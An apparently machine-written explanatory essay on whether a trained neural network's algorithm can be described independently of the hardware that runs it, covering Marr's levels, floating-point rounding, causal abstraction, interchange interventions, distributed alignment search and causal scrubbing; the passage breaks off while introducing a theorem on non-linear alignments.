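# Whether a Neural Network's Algorithm Can Be Described Apart from Its Physical Implementation

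## Levels of description, from task to chip

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the largest networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them bit by bit until the program does well on examples. The finished program may work very well even though the people who built it cannot explain how. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a trained network to try to identify the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that leads from its inputs to its outputs.

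Researchers who study how neural networks work usually describe a network's algorithm without mentioning the computer. An account of how a language model adds two numbers may mention digits and carries, perhaps particular artificial neurons, but hardly ever graphics processors or rounding. Leaving out the hardware is harmless for ordinary software, because the same sorting program runs on a laptop and on a phone, and a textbook can explain it without describing either. It is less clear that trained networks can be explained this way. A programmer knows the sorting algorithm before any machine runs it, but the algorithm attributed to a trained network is a hypothesis about the network's numbers. The computer's arithmetic on those numbers also differs slightly from the arithmetic in the network's equations.

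### Inside a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*, and in ordinary use they stay fixed once training ends. A network applies them in stages, its *layers*. A simple layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a further list of weights, and f is some simple function such as "replace every negative number with zero". The new list h goes on to the next layer. Its entries are *activations*, and unlike the weights they change with every input; each position in the list is a unit, or artificial neuron. One complete run through all the layers, from input to output, is a *forward pass*. In a language model the forward pass starts by turning each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and it ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, a design in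 which components known as attention heads also carry information between the lists that belong to different tokens.

The equation above assumes real numbers, with as many digits as they need. A computer has limited room for each number and nearly always stores it in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. When a result falls between two numbers that the format can represent, the computer rounds it. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2^24 should give 16,777,217, but this lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. As a result, a computer that rounds after each step gets 0 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 but 1 for 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, although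 both equal 1 in exact arithmetic.

The example is extreme, and the discrepancy usually affects only the last few digits. But a forward pass of a large model involves billions of additions, and their order depends on the software and the chip.

### Five levels and a toy example

Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One can describe what happens at five levels.

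| Level | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The input-output behaviour to explain | "Yes" when the pairs agree in matching or not matching |
| Algorithm | A step-by-step procedure with named intermediate quantities | Check the first pair, check the second, compare the two results |
| Ideal network | The function the weights define under exact real-number arithmetic | The equations with the trained weights filled in |
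| Deployed network | The same weights on a particular machine, with its number format, order of operations and software | Those weights in 32-bit floating point on one type of graphics processor |
| Physical machine | The circuits that do the work, with their voltages, temperatures and defects | The individual chip in the rack |

Different algorithms can perform the same task. If there are only a few shapes, a network could do equally well with a table that lists the right answer for every combination, and nothing inside it would need to correspond to "the first pair matches". Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish this network from one that compares the shapes, because both give the same answer in every case.

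To tell them apart, researchers treat an algorithm as a *causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. The pair-checking algorithm has a variable for each shape, one for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and one for the answer. An *intervention* sets one of these variables to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and lets the other rules run as usual. For example, when both pairs match, the algorithm answers "yes". Setting "the first pair matches" to false without changing the shapes makes it answer "no".

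Experimenters can do the same to a network, with activations in place of variables. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard technique, activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces the activations at a chosen location and observes how the output changes. If some group of activations represents the variable "the first pair matches", overwriting it with values from a run in which the first pair did not match should flip the answer. If the network instead used a lookup table, there would be no reason to expect such a group to exist.

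### Marr's levels and the word "implementation"

Most discussions of levels in this field go back to *Vision* (1982), by the neuroscientist David Marr, which distinguishes three. The computational level describes what a device does and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes how physical parts realise them. Marr's example was a cash register, which does addition. It may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, and it may use notched wheels or transistors to do so. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. Late in the book, Marr discusses a filter that brings out changes of brightness in an image. A formula describes the filter, a piece of retina computes roughly the same thing, and Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip for the purpose. Marr counts the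 formula, the retina and the chip as similar at the most general level of description.

The scheme's top levels transfer fairly easily to neural networks, but the bottom level is ambiguous, and writers have used "implementation" to mean quite different things. Ku and colleagues use it for the network's weights and units, which they call its physical substrate. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses deception by a language model as its example, and at this level it asks about the role of individual layers, units and attention heads. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) is worded more carefully. It refers to a "virtual substrate", such as a transformer, where neuroscience has a brain. A transformer is not a physical object and has to run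 on some machine, but none of these descriptions of the implementation level includes that machine.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, use the word "implementation" both ways in consecutive case studies. In the first, on DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, the implementation level contains the neural network itself along with other pieces of software. In the second, on the convolutional network that serves as DQN's visual front end, the network is an algorithm, and implementation means running it on a CPU, on one graphics processor or on several. They acknowledge this shift and consider it a virtue of the scheme that all three levels can be applied afresh to a component. However, the sentence "an algorithmic explanation can ignore implementation" then makes two separate claims, and someone may have good grounds for only one of them. Angelou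 (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's levels a "leaky abstraction" when people apply them to language models, and holds that any choice of where to draw the lines needs an argument.

### Two gaps

Claims about implementation are safer when they specify what implements what. The weights may implement an algorithm, and a machine implements the weights. The first claim requires evidence that the activations play the roles the algorithm assigns to its variables, and the second requires evidence that the machine computes, at least approximately, what the network's equations define.

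Interpretability research mostly studies how a network's algorithm relates to its weights. The methods Ku and colleagues group under implementation are activation patching, the geometry of activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to pick out interpretable features. All of them operate on the network as a mathematical object. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a component with a causal effect on some behaviour without saying what operation it performs. They cite work on factual recall in a GPT model, where finding the layers that carried a fact did not ensure that intervening on them would edit it effectively.

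The step from the weights to the machine that runs them gets much less attention. When Hamrick and Mohamed discuss processors, they consider how to get the answer efficiently, given memory, batch size and delay, but not whether the hardware could change the answer.

This neglect is understandable, because the separation of levels works best for digital computers. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, grants that one can discuss a sorting algorithm separately from the hardware that runs it, and doubts only that brains allow the same. The essay quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who calls the separation "anathema" to a connectionist, someone who believes that the connections between neurons are the computation. A trained network runs on a digital computer, but its own organisation resembles the kind of system for which Pillow thinks the separation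 fails, and Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. On this reasoning, the gap between algorithm and weights is the hard one, and engineers closed the gap between weights and hardware when they designed the chip. The floating-point example shows that they did not close it completely, but leaves open how much the remaining gap matters.

### A missing level, and a deeper objection

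In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had four levels instead of three, with a level of "mechanisms" such as adders, multipliers and memories between the algorithm and the basic components. Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the Fast Fourier transform, a serial procedure, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical one. Both compute the same thing, but the available mechanisms influence which algorithm is worth choosing. *Vision* keeps some of this view. Marr answers "not really" there when considering whether the levels of explanation are really independent, since the algorithm depends on the hardware's characteristics as well as on the task.

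The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini wants to restore the fourth level. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), he calls it *computational architecture*, the organised set of computing components on which an algorithm runs and which the hardware realises, such as a central processor with its memory. (In machine learning, "architecture" more often means the layout of a network's layers.) He suspects that people have underrated this level partly because Marr left it out, and reports that Tomaso Poggio, Marr's collaborator, remembers Marr doing so to keep the framework simple. Much of what separates a deployed network from an ideal one seems to belong at this level, including the number format, the units that multiply and add, and the order in which they do it. A scheme that goes straight from algorithm to silicon has no obvious place for these details.

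McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that a step from one of Marr's levels to the next mixes two different changes. Adding a level does not answer this more basic complaint. One change is of grain, from larger parts to the smaller parts that compose them. The other is of context, from what a part contributes to the whole to what it is taken by itself. The context can change while the grain stays the same. For example, the same processor instruction, storing a number at an address, may set the carry digit of a sum at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. Once the two changes are separated, there is no reason to expect exactly three levels of organisation. McClamrock treats the number as an empirical matter for each system. It could be zero, or it could be many, as in a computer where one virtual machine runs inside another and further software carries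 out the basic steps of an algorithm.

That last possibility describes deployed networks rather well, since layers of numerical software separate the weights from the circuits. So the five levels in the table are a convenient division, and someone with other purposes might distinguish more.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, defend Marr by arguing that his levels are kinds of analysis, each with its own questions, and were never layers of organisation. McClamrock holds a similar view, in which the levels are three perspectives that one can take on any level of organisation. Bechtel and Shagrir add that the algorithmic perspective is worth having because some patterns of organisation produce the same result in very different materials. For example, two components that inhibit each other can form a switch with two stable states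 over a broad range of settings, and one can know this without knowing what the components are. Without such patterns, an investigator could only simulate each mechanism in full detail. This is a good argument for algorithmic description wherever such patterns exist, but experiments have to determine whether trained networks contain them.

McClamrock's paper also discusses when one may ignore the machine. A device that overflows only on enormous numbers is an adder for nearly all purposes, but one that overflows on anything above 7 probably is not. The idealisation has to fit the device's real behaviour within some normal range of working conditions, and McClamrock suspects that no general rule settles how close the fit must be. Treating a deployed network as if it were the ideal one is the same kind of idealisation, so how fair it is may depend on the network and the behaviour being explained.

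Disagreement over the two gaps has produced four positions. The most common among interpretability researchers is that an algorithm is distinct from whatever implements it and that interventions can show which algorithm a network runs. The main formal tool for this position is causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on an algorithm and matching interventions on a network have matching effects. Critics of that tool argue that the researcher's choice of how to map activations to the algorithm's variables determines which algorithm is found. Others hold that the thing to describe is the system that actually runs, including its rounding and its software. The most radical view is that some learned computations belong to one physical device and would not work on another. These camps disagree partly about facts, such as whether a trained network contains a compact algorithm and whether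 rounding and the order of operations change it. They also disagree about whether hardware faults, in which a machine returns something other than what its design specifies, count as noise, malfunction or part of the computation. And they disagree about what it would take to verify that a network runs the algorithm someone attributes to it.

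## The case that the algorithm stands apart from its implementation

The best-known argument that an algorithm is distinct from whatever implements it comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to any one physical state, because mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel it although their nervous systems differ greatly, and a suitably built robot might feel it too. He was objecting to the view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. His argument relies on multiple realizability, which Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) defines as one cognitive kind having more than one relevantly different physical realiser, actually or possibly.

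The argument is stronger for algorithms than it was for minds. Nobody doubts that a laptop and a phone can run the same sorting procedure, but whether a robot could feel pain is a hard question.

It also has a practical side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be another 1, because they know what the pedestrian has seen, knows and intends. A description of nerve cells and muscle contractions would not support the same prediction. People learn the emergency number, notice accidents and move their fingers in countless ways that may have nothing physical in common, so an observer who looked only at physiology would miss the regularity.

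David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim replied that identities can be relative to a domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are both true if they refer to different weeks, and pain may likewise be one thing in humans and another in molluscs. In the usual scientific example, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas and something else in a plasma, yet philosophers of science treat it as a textbook case of reducing one theory to another. This reply does little to weaken algorithmic explanation. Someone who explains a network by its algorithm can agree that, in this network, the algorithm is a particular pattern of activations, and will want to find that pattern. But the reply does rule out concluding that a particular network's implementation doesn't matter just because its algorithm could run on anything.

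Putnam later used the argument against his own earlier view, holding that systems in different computational states could share a mental state. Similarly, knowing a network's task is not enough to identify its algorithm, as with the lookup table in the toy example.

### The same weights on different chips

Commercial language models are a clearer example than any in the philosophy of mind. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes serving its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs under "strict equivalence standards". Anthropic has since added AMD's processors. According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, a public filing describes the company's computing capacity as a "single, fungible pool", in which software sends each job to the chips where it is most productive.

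Moving a model to a new kind of chip requires work on the code that runs it rather than on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* reports that Anthropic told investors one of its models needed about three days to get another running on an AMD chip, at least for processing prompts. The first model ported or wrote almost all of the kernels, the low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. Earlier moves of this kind took dozens of engineers six to 12 months. An analyst quoted by Mint says switching is still difficult, more so for training models than for running them.

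This is good evidence that users can treat the weights as what matters and the chip as replaceable, but weaker evidence that the chips all compute the same function. A company needs equivalence standards because different kernels can give different results, and a standard that satisfies users could be too loose for an exact account of the computation.

### A definition of implementation

If something stays the same when the chip changes, we should be able to say exactly what it is. Early definitions of implementation required only that someone could pair the states of a physical system with the states of a computation, so far too many systems counted as implementing a given computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a stricter definition based on interventions.

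Take two causal models, a low-level one L (such as the equations of a network) and a high-level one H (such as the pair-checking algorithm). Run(L) stands for the values that all of L's variables have once L has run, and L_i for the model L after an intervention i. Two maps connect the models. The map τ (tau) turns a complete set of values for L into a complete set for H, and the map ω (omega) turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an *exact transformation* of L if

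τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The left side describes an experimenter who intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. The right side describes one who translates the intervention first and carries it out on the algorithm. Both must end up with the same values. The two models then agree about what happens in an ordinary run and also about what would happen under any of these interventions.

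Interventions that set different variables must also have the same effect in either order, and if two interventions set the same variable, the second must override the first. Without these rules, it would make little sense to speak of changing one variable while leaving the others alone.

Exact transformation is very general, and the definition of implementation uses two special cases of it. One is *constructive abstraction*. The investigator sorts the low-level variables into groups, one for each high-level variable, and may leave some out. For each group, a separate map takes the values of its variables to a value of the high-level variable. If the τ and ω built from these maps satisfy the equation, H is a constructive abstraction of L. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every constructive abstraction can be built by dropping some variables, merging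 others into one, and merging values. For example, if a bird has learned to peck at anything red, an account of its pecking can merge crimson and scarlet into a single value.

The other special case is *translation*, which recodes the low-level variables reversibly. Any such recoding gives an exact transformation. For example, one can replace two numbers with their sum and difference and still recover the originals. Recoding changes what counts as a simple intervention, because raising the sum while holding the difference fixed changes both original numbers.

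L *implements* H if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. The investigator may therefore first redescribe the network in new variables and then group those variables. Whether L implements H depends on which translations are permitted. If every reversible recoding is permitted, then under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result for what they consider a minimal notion of implementation.

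### Both sides are models

Geiger, Harding and Icard note that their definition relates two causal models, which are mathematical objects. Any precise claim that a brain or a chip implements a computation therefore has to start with a mathematical model of the brain or chip. This step is easy to miss with neural networks because a network is already a set of equations, but those equations are distinct from the machine that runs them. Anyone claiming that a graphics processor implements an algorithm must first choose whether to model the processor as doing exact arithmetic, as doing floating-point arithmetic in a certain order, or as a collection of circuits with voltages. The definition works with any of these models and does not determine which is accurate.

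The theory suggests a possible way to cross both gaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example from computer hardware, in which a model of the assembly code is an exact transformation of a more detailed model of operations on bits of memory. Exact transformations also compose, provided that their maps are compatible. If the arithmetic is an exact transformation of the circuits, and the algorithm is an exact transformation of the arithmetic, then the algorithm is an exact transformation of the circuits. This is probably the best theoretical argument for separation, because it gives conditions under which an investigator can safely ignore the lower levels.

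If the middle link is the ideal network, however, it can't strictly be an exact transformation of any digital machine. The definition requires τ to reach every possible setting of the higher-level model, and a network with real-valued activations has infinitely many settings, while a digital machine has finitely many. A model of the network in its actual number format can be an exact transformation, and so can the pair-checking algorithm, which needs only a handful of values. An algorithm may thus be an exact transformation of a machine even though the textbook equations in between only approximate what the machine does.

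### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a network for the matching task from the toy example, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Its thirteen variables are four inputs, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each input x1 to x4 is 0 or 1, for two possible shapes. The first layer computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
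h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The second layer computes

k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
k3 = max(0, h1 + h2)
k4 = max(0, h3 + h4)

and the output is

y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)

The function max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU in machine learning. The network answers "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. The minus signs in the last line are essential because, with +0.99 in both places, two mismatched pairs would give y = 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no".

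The algorithm is a circuit with three identical gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B1 compares the first pair, B2 compares the second, and C compares B1 with B2. The alignment between the network and the circuit assigns h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 when they are equal. It assigns h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way, and y to C. It leaves out the second layer because that layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

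In the input (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, while in (1,1,0,0) both pairs match. We can run the network on both inputs and copy the values of the third and fourth first-layer units from the (1,1,0,0) run into the (1,1,0,1) run. The corresponding intervention on the circuit copies the value of B2.

| | Input (1,1,0,1) | Input (1,1,0,0) | First input, with h3 and h4 from the second |
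|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (h1 to h4) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second layer (k1 to k4) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit's B1 and B2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Circuit's answer | No | Yes | Yes |

The network and the circuit both change from "no" to "yes", as they should. But this swap is an easy test, because it makes the first layer identical to the one in the second run. A harder test starts from (1,0,0,1), where neither pair matches and the answer is "yes". Copying h3 and h4 from (1,1,0,0), another "yes" input, makes the first layer (1,0,0,0) and the output 0.01, which means "no", although both original inputs gave "yes". The circuit also changes to "no", because B1 is 0 and B2 has become 1.

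It isn't necessary to try every swap. Let a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4. On any input, a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the second pair. Everything after the first layer depends only on a and b, and the output simplifies to

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

This is 0 when a and b are both 0, 0.01 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1, because the second term brings the total down to −1.98. So the network agrees with the circuit under every swap of this kind. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version with three shapes and checked it with a program. The larger version has 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to combine one input with values from two others.

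The proof covers only values that the first layer produces. If an experimenter set h1 and h2 both to 5 and left h3 and h4 at 0, the first pair would count as matching under the equality test, but y would be 0.1 and the network would output "no". The definition handles this by allowing the maps to be partial, meaning undefined for values that never arise. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. The difference between "yes" and "no" is only 0.01, and a number format too coarse to distinguish 0.99 from 1 would erase it.

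### Interchange interventions

The swap in this example is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that replaces activations in the network's run on a base input with those from its run on a source input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction, so a perfect implementation scores 1.

The method has an advantage over setting activations to arbitrary numbers, because the network produced each swapped value on some real input. The combination of values may still be new, although (1,0,0,0) was new only in the sense that neither run contained it. Researchers also have to know where to look. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that in work from 2020 to 2022, researchers had to guess which alignments to test and might have missed structure that was there.

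Guessing is especially risky if one looks only at individual units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show why in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network treats its two inputs, each 0 or 1, as a point in the plane, and its two hidden units hold the point's coordinates after a 20-degree rotation. It adds these coordinates, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. It gives the right answer for all four input combinations.

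The obvious alignment assigns the first unit to p and the second to q. The units hold −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0,1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1,1). If an experimenter copies the first unit's value from the (1,1) run into the (0,1) run, the algorithm predicts "true", because p and q are now both true. But the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "false". So the alignment fails, even though the network contains both p and q.

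The experimenter can fix this by undoing the rotation before swapping, since the choice of axes was arbitrary. Rotating the activations for (0,1) back by 20 degrees gives 0 and 1, and the experimenter can then replace the first coordinate with a 1. Rotating the result forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". By the definition, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a translation of this network but not of the network as it stands, at least under the obvious alignment.

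### Searching for the right rotation

In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to find it. The method represents the activations h in new coordinates

z = Qh

where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that it rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. It reserves some coordinates of z for each variable of the algorithm. For each base and source, it swaps the coordinates reserved for one variable, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run. It then adjusts Q by gradient descent, the same technique that trains networks, so that the outputs come closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

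They tried it on a three-layer network trained on the matching task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network solved the task perfectly even for objects it had not seen in training. With 16 units in a layer and eight coordinates for each of the two relations ("first pair matches" and "second pair matches"), the search reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment that a brute-force search found with groups of individual units scored 0.60, and the unit-by-unit alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. A rotation was needed because training had spread both relations across the same units.

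Two further results support the finding. A rival algorithm that replaced the two relations with a variable for the first object's identity scored about 0.5, no better than chance. The researchers also tried and failed to split the coordinates for "first pair matches" into separate parts for the two objects. The network seems to represent the relation itself, not just the shapes from which it could later be computed.

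A second experiment, which had a different result, used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. The search again reached a perfect score of 1.00, but this time the coordinates for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for each word. They stored the two words rather than a judgement about whether one entails the other. The search can therefore reach a perfect score even when the account of what a variable represents is mistaken, and finding the mistake here took a further intervention.

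A flexible search might find an algorithm in any network. To check, the researchers ran theirs on untrained networks with random weights. Small networks gave no improvement over chance, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can't construct new behaviour from random structure. The result is only partly reassuring, because large models have a great deal of structure to search through. The scores for the matching network were also the best of three runs, computed on the same data used for the search. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which uses the method to look for number variables, instead evaluates the rotation on held-out interventions, a better test of whether an alignment generalises.

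Later versions relax the method's constraints. In the original, researchers have to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, learns this number instead, using an adjustable mask that determines how much each coordinate takes part in the swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation, and some coordinates hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

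None of these methods requires a model of the chip, but they assume that rotating the activations and then rotating them back leaves them unchanged. This is true of real numbers but only approximately true in floating point. Because the score counts final answers, such errors matter only when the network is already close to changing its answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with "perfect precision and accuracy", unlike people who study brains or economies. This fairly describes access to the stored numbers, but those numbers have themselves been rounded. Strictly speaking, researchers experiment on a deployed network and usually attribute the result to the ideal one. To extend the claim to another chip, they can repeat the swaps there.

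### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test predictions that the output will change, but one can also test predictions that it will stay the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) makes this second kind of test systematic. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's actual computation, a simpler graph that is supposed to explain it, and a mapping from each node of the simpler graph to a node of the real one. Wherever the simpler graph has an arrow, the real graph must have one between the corresponding nodes.

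The hypothesis implies that some activations can be replaced without hurting the model's performance. If a node is supposed to represent some feature of the input, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that has the same feature. If a node is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on a random input. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the inputs, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It then compares the model's average performance with and without them. A large drop means that the hypothesis is incomplete.

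In the thirteen-variable network, for instance, the second pair of the input (1,1,0,1) doesn't match, and neither does the second pair of (0,1,1,0). According to the circuit, replacing the first input's h3 and h4 values with those from the second should therefore not change the output. The swap changes the first layer from (0,0,0,1) to (0,0,1,0), and the output stays at 0.01.

Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with those from other inputs, rather than follow the common practice of setting them to zero or to their average. The rest of the model may work only if a component's values fall in a certain range, even if those values carry no relevant information. Zeroing them would then damage the model and make the component look important. The group applied the procedure to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One hypothesis was that two attention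 heads check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero.

Causal scrubbing checks only whether a node separates inputs into the same classes as the hypothesis does. It doesn't check which activation goes with which value, so a hypothesis that h3 and h4 represent "the second pair differs" would do as well as one that they represent "the second pair matches". Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say this limitation arises because the procedure never intervenes on the high-level model and uses it only to choose which inputs to swap.

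Its assumption about arithmetic is easier to see than alignment search's. The graph of the computation must give the same result as the model on every input in the dataset, yet researchers often rewrite it in a more convenient form, for example by splitting a sum into its terms. This doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, but it can in floating point. The hypothesis is then about the ideal network, or about any deployed network close enough to it that the difference would not measurably change average performance.

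### Prediction and control

Even a perfect account of the algorithm adds no causal facts to those already in the weights. Anyone with the weights and a computer can find out what the network does under any intervention by running it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the same point, and say the problem with such low-level explanations is that they don't help people understand the principles behind a model's behaviour. To be useful, a description of the algorithm has to be shorter than the low-level explanation and apply more widely.

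If the implementation relation holds, someone who knows the alignment can set "second pair matches" to true and know what the network will answer without working through its equations. This kind of control is easier than prediction, which concerns inputs that nobody has tried. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the pair-by-pair procedure and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed with arrows. A list of the child's past answers would not justify that expectation.

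They cite a comparable result for language models. Huang and colleagues located causally meaningful variables and used them to predict behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. For instance, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models succeeded when they matched the new input to the algorithm they already had. This kind of evidence matters most for the separation view because it shows that an algorithmic description can help predict behaviour in a way that a record of inputs and outputs could not.

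Looking inside a model does not guarantee better predictions, though. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the outcomes no better than agents with only the transcript. This suggests that access to the activations helps little without a tested hypothesis about the algorithm. The result does not count directly against causal abstraction, because a tool for reading activations is not such a hypothesis.

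Geiger, Harding and Icard add a condition on the alignment. An algorithm helps to predict behaviour on new inputs only if the network turns those inputs into the right values of the algorithm's variables, and they doubt that this will happen when the alignment is foreign to how the network works. They see this as part of the reason to favour rotations and other linear maps, but expect that some networks will need more complicated ones.

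## The case that the choice of mapping decides the algorithm

If any reversible recoding is allowed as an alignment map, a network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. Critics of causal abstraction conclude that saying "this network runs that algorithm" conveys little until someone specifies which maps are allowed. This objection began as an argument about rocks and walls, and critics have recently supported it with a theorem and with experiments on language models.

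### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's theorem, which *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes in full, concerns automata without inputs or outputs. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992. Shagrir recounts in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that Searle argued the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor.

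The argument depends on how one defines the states. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, so that over four seconds it goes through A, B, A, B. A rock that exchanges heat and light with its surroundings is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over the same four seconds it goes through four different states, s1 to s4. If we define "A" as "s1 or s3" and "B" as "s2 or s4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Other definitions would give it any other sequence.

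An obvious objection is that these definitions only redescribe what the rock happened to do. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a proper account of implementation. One natural requirement is that the system would still have followed the automaton's rule if it had been in a different state or received a different input. This counterfactual requirement is not enough by itself, because, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, someone who may define states as arbitrary lists of alternatives can satisfy it too. Chalmers therefore also requires that the automaton's state be a list of separate parts, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, with matching causal relations among them. To implement the pair-checking algorithm, for example, a system would need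 one part for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches".

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) replied to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop argued that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton passes through. Even if that is true, it does little to undermine explanations of neural networks, because a trace doesn't show what would happen under other inputs or interventions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues against Putnam that relabelling a wall's states afterwards doesn't make the wall produce independent outputs for different inputs, so it scores about zero on the paper's measure of intelligence.

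A version of the triviality problem also arises for neural networks, even though they have real inputs, outputs and parts, and researchers can intervene on any activation. Causal abstraction already requires the right counterfactuals and, after a translation, the right components, but the translation itself can be as contrived as Putnam's definitions.

### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the task the network performs. The alignment map may apply any reversible function to each layer's activations, and "perfectly" means with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

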